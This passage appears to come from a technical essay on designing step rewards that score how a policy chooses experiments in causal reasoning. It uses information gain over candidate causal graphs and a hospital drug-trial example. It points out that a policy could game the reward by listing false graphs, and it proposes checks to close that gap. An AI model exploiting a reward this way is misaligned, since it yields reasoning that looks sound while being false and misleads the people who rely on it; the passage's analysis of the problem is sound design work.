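where H measures uncertainty in bits. If four graphs are equally likely and setting A would change C in two of them, a reliable experiment is worth 1 bit. If C would change in all four, it is worth nothing. A step reward could therefore score the choice of experiment before anyone runs it. In the hospital, a randomised trial would be a good choice, because it should find that the drug helps if patients were severely ill before treatment, and that it harms if the drug caused much of the severe illness.

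On its own, this reward would be easy to exploit because it depends on the graphs the policy lists. A policy could propose two false graphs and earn the full reward for an experiment that separates them. The reward would also have to depend on whether the policy's stated predictions match the result, whether it changes its conclusion accordingly, and whether it identifies the assumption or experiment that supports each arrow.

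A program can check most of this, but the result has to come from a real trial, which is slow and expensive. No trial can answer a counterfactual question about an individual patient. In that case, a step reward could check only that the trace states the assumption it relies on, such as the independent outcomes assumed in RLCausal, or gives the range of answers that the evidence allows.
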